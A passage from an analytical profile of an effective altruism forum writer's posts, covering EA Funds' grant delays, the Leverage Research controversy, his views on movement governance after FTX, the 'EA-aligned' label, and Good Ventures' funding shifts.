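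A reader, gergo, asked what the list was for. Gergo found it amusing that much of the press thought EA was a coordinated, Illuminati-like movement, but said that posting a list of critical articles without explanation could give that impression. Gaensbauer answered that policymakers read POLITICO, so people in EA ought to know how it portrayed them, and that the list would help anyone who wanted to write a reply. He doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile to EA, since Bordelon's reports on other lobbies seemed just as critical. He thought a few of the articles had got to the root of "a perceived AI safety agenda" as thoroughly as anyone could. He was considering writing a reply himself, but his list of Forum posts from the following year doesn't include one.

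In the other post, Gaensbauer asked what evidence there was for or against the theory that EA interests had motivated the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Two of the board members who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and Gaensbauer took it as obvious that those ties had influenced their views on AI safety. He found some of the conspiracy theories ridiculous, but he also distrusted the simpler story that the directors had acted on their own. He and most effective altruists found that story comfortable, but he thought it still had major holes.

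The post's only answer said that Altman's removal could be explained without an EA motive. According to press reports, OpenAI executives had told the board that Altman often lied, and he had tried to push Toner off the board on a pretext. The respondent knew of almost no evidence that EA or AI safety had mattered, apart from who was on the board.

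## What does he say about power, trust and culture in the movement?

Gaensbauer's views on power in EA come mostly from complaints about particular organisations. His best-received complaint was a July 2018 post about two donation funds.

### Two funds that rarely made grants

CEA launched Effective Altruism Funds in February 2017 with four funds, for global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future and the EA community. Donors paid into a fund and its manager chose the recipients, which was supposed to save donors time and produce better choices. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, managed both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Community Fund.

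Gaensbauer reported that by July 2018 each of Beckstead's funds had made one grant: about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and about $83,000 to EA Sweden. The first fund had over $1 million left and the second almost $600,000. The other two managers had been much more active. Elie Hassenfeld had given $1.5 million in April alone to a charity that treats schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Lewis Bollard had given $750,000 to animal groups over two months.

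Gaensbauer had already emailed CEA about this. In April a staff member told him to expect more grants and updates before July, and another promised donors a post within a couple of weeks. Neither had happened when he published. He didn't blame the staff, because nobody inside CEA seemed to have told them anything.

He also thought CEA had given donors the wrong idea of where their money would go. The funds' web pages discouraged donors who preferred established organisations, because Beckstead had a record of backing new ones. But in an April update, Beckstead wrote that he would mostly support organisations he already knew, about once a year, and had no time to vet unsolicited proposals from small projects. He directed those proposals to EA Grants, the CEA programme that gave Gaensbauer a grant that year, but it was closed to applications. Gaensbauer urged donors to stop giving to both funds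 until CEA published a new plan or found more managers.

The post dates these balances to April, but gives the same month for much smaller ones of $348,167 and $206,271. The smaller figures probably come from a January post by Henry Stanley, who had been complaining about the funds for longer. The inconsistency affects any estimate of how fast the money accumulated, but either way very little of it had been paid out.

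Beckstead replied the same day. He had just recommended grants that would use up all the money in both funds. An influx of cryptocurrency donations had made this more urgent. He had made few grants before then because he could make most of the ones he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had more money. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, and said this was under consideration.

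This dealt with the delay but made the funds look less useful. If Open Philanthropy could pay for most of the grants Beckstead liked, a small donor who gave to his funds wasn't adding much.

On 1 August, Gaensbauer asked why CEA hadn't anticipated this, and why it hadn't corrected its descriptions once it knew. Beckstead answered that the pages had never included a promise to focus on new organisations, though he regretted a sentence saying he was "likely" to keep funding them, where "may" would have been better. Gaensbauer accepted that Beckstead had acted in good faith, apologised for other people's accusations in the thread, and blamed CEA instead. That seems fair, since CEA ran the website used to ask people for money.

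The new grants, which gave over $1 million to five well-known organisations, including MIRI and CEA itself, with a very short justification, caused more trouble. Gaensbauer posted a comment at the request of someone who wanted to stay anonymous. The comment asked whether this was "a joke or a calculated insult". Gaensbauer disagreed with part of the comment because he saw nothing wrong with the recipients spending money on salaries or childcare for their staff.

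A later CEA update, *EA Funds*, announced that Beckstead would step down from both funds and that an automated system would remind managers of their balances every quarter. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* then named a chair and four other members for the Long-Term Future Fund, including Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. Gaensbauer praised the fund's 2019 grants for reaching people other donors would have missed.

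So he got much of what he had asked for. It's less clear that he caused it, since Stanley had complained earlier and Beckstead said CEA was already considering a new manager.

### Leverage Research

Less than two weeks after criticising CEA for its lack of transparency, Gaensbauer defended an event linked to a far more secretive organisation. Leverage Research, founded by Geoff Anders, studied psychology and ran the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014, which came before CEA's EA Global conferences. On 3 August 2018, an anonymous user, throwaway (2018), wrote in *Leverage Research* that the organisation had used over 100 person-years of work and spent $2.02 million between 2012 and 2016. Throwaway thought it had done little apparent good, and noted that its website was missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Paradigm Academy, which throwaway called Leverage's successor, was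 about to host a new EA Summit, and throwaway wanted people to know this before attending.

An archived copy of the thread omits most commenters' names, but replies identify Gaensbauer as the main defender of the Summit. One thanks "Evan" for his comments. Another, signed Jeff, disputes what "Evan" said about Leverage and Paradigm in a comment whose author describes himself as an organiser from Vancouver. A further comment, which endorses a fairly sympathetic view of Leverage by CEA's former chief executive Tara MacAulay, is probably also his, but no reply names its author.

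Gaensbauer disclosed that the Summit's organisers had invited him and that one of them had consulted him about how to present it. He wrote that he had often criticised Leverage and Anders in person, but had come to think Leverage had changed. He argued that Paradigm was now a distinct organisation, so Leverage's reputation shouldn't count against the Summit. He also dismissed claims that Leverage resembled a cult as hearsay, because the people making them gave no details.

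Replies in the same thread weakened both arguments. Anders told Jeff that he ran both Leverage and Paradigm and that their staff coordinated closely. Jeff concluded that people could reasonably judge Paradigm by what they knew of Leverage, though he accepted that the second name wasn't a way to escape a bad reputation.

At least one complaint was first-hand and detailed. An applicant to the Pareto Fellowship, which Leverage had helped to run, described the interview from notes taken straight afterwards. The interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching an introspection technique called "belief reporting", then had the applicant talk at length, without thinking, about humanity's future. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated", and another applicant later described the same exercise as "supremely disconcerting". Gaensbauer had seen the first account, because he mentioned it in a reply.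 That account was also relevant to the Summit, because one of the interviewers was now a main organiser.

He was more persuasive about who gets to speak for EA. CEA supported the Summit and was sending a speaker, but he objected to people treating CEA's approval as the test of an event's legitimacy, since groups around the world ran their own events. In both disputes he wanted the movement to depend less on CEA. This may partly explain why he was much easier on Leverage, which had published very little about its research.

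Leverage later conceded some of the criticism. In 2019 Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had joined Leverage after running CEA, said it had been a mistake to remove Leverage's old website from the archive. By July 2020 Leverage appeared to have only four people.

### The notes after FTX

In a February 2023 note, Gaensbauer wrote that after FTX collapsed in November 2022, he had cried when he learned, for the fifth or sixth time, that close friends in the movement had lost everything. He had cried again the day he wrote the note, over a TIME article on sexual harassment in EA, because he knew several of the people interviewed.

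In a note from 24 January, Gaensbauer took up an old complaint that CEA said it didn't want to be the "government of Effective Altruism" but acted like one anyway. He thought CEA was more like the police, and that the de facto government, "maybe from 2014-2020", was Open Philanthropy together with Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy helped to give away. In his view, the rise and then the fall of FTX had changed this, and now nobody governed the movement or could govern it.

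The funding partly supports this. In 2018, the two funds he had criticised held about $1.6 million from ordinary donors, and the Open Philanthropy employee who ran both gave them lower priority than his main job. But 2014 looks too early. The Community Fund's web page, written no earlier than 2017, said that Open Philanthropy had "recently announced" it would start considering grants in effective altruism. Before then, Good Ventures was a major donor to charities that people in EA recommended, but it had much less influence over the groups building the movement.

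The claim about FTX is also too strong if it is about total giving. FTX's Future Fund had committed about $130 million by mid-2022, a few months after it opened. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, had given away more than $4 billion by 2025, according to Fortune. FTX mattered more in longtermism and movement-building, where much of its money went, and people were planning around the much larger sums they expected from it.

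A big funder also has less power than a government, because it can't make rules for people who don't need its money. Someone living on an ordinary salary and giving to malaria charities could ignore Open Philanthropy, but an organisation with no other likely funder couldn't, so the comparison works quite well for those groups. Gaensbauer gave no examples of CEA acting as the police, so that half of the metaphor is harder to assess.

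His note about CEA's board, posted eight days earlier, supports his concern even after he replaced Karnofsky with Ord in its list of members, because the list includes Beckstead. In 2018 Beckstead worked for the movement's largest funder, sat on CEA's board and managed two of CEA's funds, and he later ran the FTX Future Fund. Gaensbauer didn't make this argument, though in another note he complained that Karnofsky, by his own count, sat on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's.

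The idea that nobody could govern EA after FTX has held up less well. In 2023, the chairs of two EA Funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, and were only then planning to step down to separate the two organisations. Sarah Cheng, who worked at CEA, later wrote that CEA hadn't previously seen itself as having a leadership role but now did to some extent. She thought that being responsible for the movement's direction required using some power.

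On 15 January, Gaensbauer wrote that people in EA hadn't taken many whistleblowers seriously enough, and that listening to them might have prevented a lot of the damage or at least ended it sooner. His one example was a 2019 review by Simon Knutsson, a researcher who had written about problems in EA and related research communities from his own experience.

ChanaMessinger, another Forum user, asked him to be more concrete. Messinger didn't think ignored whistleblowers were the reason so much had gone wrong, but might agree with "something that rhymes with that". The request for specifics was reasonable. FTX only opened in 2019, so Knutsson's review is poor evidence that anyone had warned the movement about it. To make the point about FTX, Gaensbauer needed an example of someone reporting a specific problem there and someone in EA dismissing it. The Leverage thread would have been a better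 example of the general pattern, but Gaensbauer was one of the people who dismissed the concerns raised there.

He was also sure that one scandal wouldn't kill effective altruism. In a note of 11 January, he pointed out that socialism, communism and fascism had all made comebacks despite their histories. A user called niplav replied that small, young movements die more easily, and that EA appealed to a narrow type of person and depended more on current intellectual trends. Niplav had looked for research on whether small movements die faster and found none.

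Niplav's objection is a good one because Gaensbauer's three examples were mass movements that had governed countries. Still, Gaensbauer has been right so far. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a departing member of CEA's staff wrote that the Forum team had hit all its growth goals for 2025, but wasn't convinced that the part of EA that tries to work out how to do the most good was healthy. That doubt is closer to niplav's other worry, that the movement could carry on as a hollow version of itself.

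### Language and image

Before FTX collapsed, Gaensbauer was writing about how the movement came across to newcomers and outsiders. In July 2022 he published *The Term "EA-Aligned" Carries Baggage*, which got 7 points and no comments. A search had found the phrase in 440 Forum posts. He thought it was an odd phrase for a movement to use, since nobody calls themselves "feminist-aligned" or "vegan-aligned".

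He understood that "aligned" was meant to cover both the way of reasoning about evidence and the moral values that EA asks people to share. But newcomers had become visibly uncomfortable when he casually asked whether they were aligned. Even people who had been around for a while might take it to mean accepting longtermism, giving away part of their income or not eating meat. Staff at an organisation might worry about losing donations if they weren't aligned enough. He had switched to "participants in EA" and "EA-affiliated", which describe what people do or whom they work with rather than what they believe.

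That October, *Is "EA aligned" a useful phrase?* (Young, 2022) reported a small poll in which most respondents found the phrase useful shorthand. But people who were less socially involved, or cared less about existential risk, were much more likely to feel that they weren't "ingroup" enough. The second result fits Gaensbauer's suspicion that the phrase had picked up a narrower meaning. Only 63 people had voted when Young wrote up the results, and they were unlikely to include anyone the language had already driven away.

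Eleven days after the post on "EA-aligned", Gaensbauer began his sequence on how people perceive EA. He thought that just publishing a correction almost always failed, so he wanted to describe the movement accurately and forcefully enough to "set the record straight permanently".

Explaining EA was always going to be difficult because people misunderstand it in incompatible ways. Scott Alexander made fun of this in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, written after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis. Some critics thought effective altruists were naive children who couldn't cope with politics, while others thought they had secretly taken over Washington. An account that reassures the second group could easily confirm the first group's view.

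Gaensbauer also thought jokes had become one of the main influences on how people saw EA. In a comment written in the mock-solemn style of his meme group, he said that others in the movement had asked him to rein in the memes and that he couldn't. However seriously he meant this, the comment doesn't fit well with the hope of permanently correcting the movement's image.

### The reply to Elizabeth

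By late 2024 he was writing about people who had left the movement, prompted by the podcast *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, in which Elizabeth talked with TimothyTelleenLawton (2024), a friend who had stayed. She had quit earlier that year because she felt nobody was listening to her warnings, including her complaint that vegan advocates in EA were careless with the truth about health. She called her younger self "a naive idiot" for taking things at face value, but said that using her naivety to excuse the movement would reflect badly on it.

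Gaensbauer replied after hearing only a few minutes of the episode. He thought she was being too hard on herself, and argued that her description would apply to hundreds of her friends, many of whom had stayed longer or promoted EA more. He said she should tell them so to their faces if she believed it, and otherwise stop saying it about herself. LessWrong readers downvoted the comment, apparently because they thought he was calling all these people idiots. He explained that he had meant the opposite and would have downvoted it too if he had read it that way.

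Even with the clarification, the argument doesn't quite work. Elizabeth could fairly judge herself because she knew what she had noticed and ignored at the time, but she couldn't fairly judge hundreds of other people without knowing the same about them. He quoted her remark about excuses, but his reply discussed whether she had been naive and didn't say whether the movement had deserved her trust.

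He engaged more with her objection that EA "recruits so heavily and dogmatically among college students". He brought up Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's EA group, who wrote *University EA Groups Need Fixing* in 2023 as he was leaving the movement. Banerjee criticised the groups' standards of reasoning, thought their retreats could be manipulative and argued that paying student organisers might do harm. Banerjee based this mostly on Columbia and on conversations with organisers at other selective American universities.

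Gaensbauer had known other students who built EA groups and then quit because they felt the community had betrayed them. He expected more to follow, including some still in high school, and wrote that the movement might leave them "chewed up and spit out" and ashamed of having recruited others. This is one of his harshest descriptions of EA, written the year after he stopped organising, and it supports Elizabeth's case more than his own. He didn't say how common such experiences were, and students who enjoyed a group or drifted away from it have little reason to write about it.

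Others discussing *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* were more interested in whether EA should put integrity or impact first. One commenter thought that until the movement learned to put integrity first, it wasn't ready for as much power as it had at the height of FTX. Another said they would rather give the next million dollars to animal welfare than to a foundation for improving how people in EA reason, and found Elizabeth's evidence too thin to change their mind.

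### Moskovitz leaves the Forum

In 2023, Gaensbauer considered how much the movement depended on Moskovitz's personality. He joked that Moskovitz should adopt a bolder public persona, then took it back the next day for fairly serious reasons. He argued that Moskovitz made fewer enemies for EA by being private and predictable and not picking fights. He also thought that if Moskovitz's software company, Asana, went bankrupt, the movement would suffer far less than it had from FTX.

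In April 2025, after Moskovitz quit the EA Forum, people worried about what this meant for their funding. Gaensbauer thought Moskovitz's departure might well be linked to a fall in Good Ventures' support for EA projects, but that many effective altruists could be overestimating how strong the link was. He noted that other wealthy donors avoided the Forum without falling out with the movement. He suggested watching the size and type of grants made over the rest of the year.

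The size of the grants supports his view. Fortune put Moskovitz and Tuna's giving in 2025 at $600 million, about 15% of everything they had given since signing the Giving Pledge in 2010. That is well above their yearly average, though some of the money may have been promised before April.

The type of grants matters more to people in EA, and the relationship had begun to change in that respect before Moskovitz left. In June 2024, Berger (2024) said in *An update from Good Ventures* that the foundation generally planned to keep increasing its grants in existing areas but was pulling out of a few smaller ones. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had restricted what Open Philanthropy could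 fund. Moskovitz wrote in one of his last Forum comments that he couldn't control the norms EA chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

If Habryka is right, leaving the Forum was a late sign of a decision that had already affected some groups' funding. In that case, Gaensbauer could be right that the exit itself changed little, but people close to the rationalist community still had good reason to worry. The $600 million total can't settle this, because Good Ventures could give more every year to global health and AI safety while cutting off the groups Moskovitz no longer wanted to be associated with.
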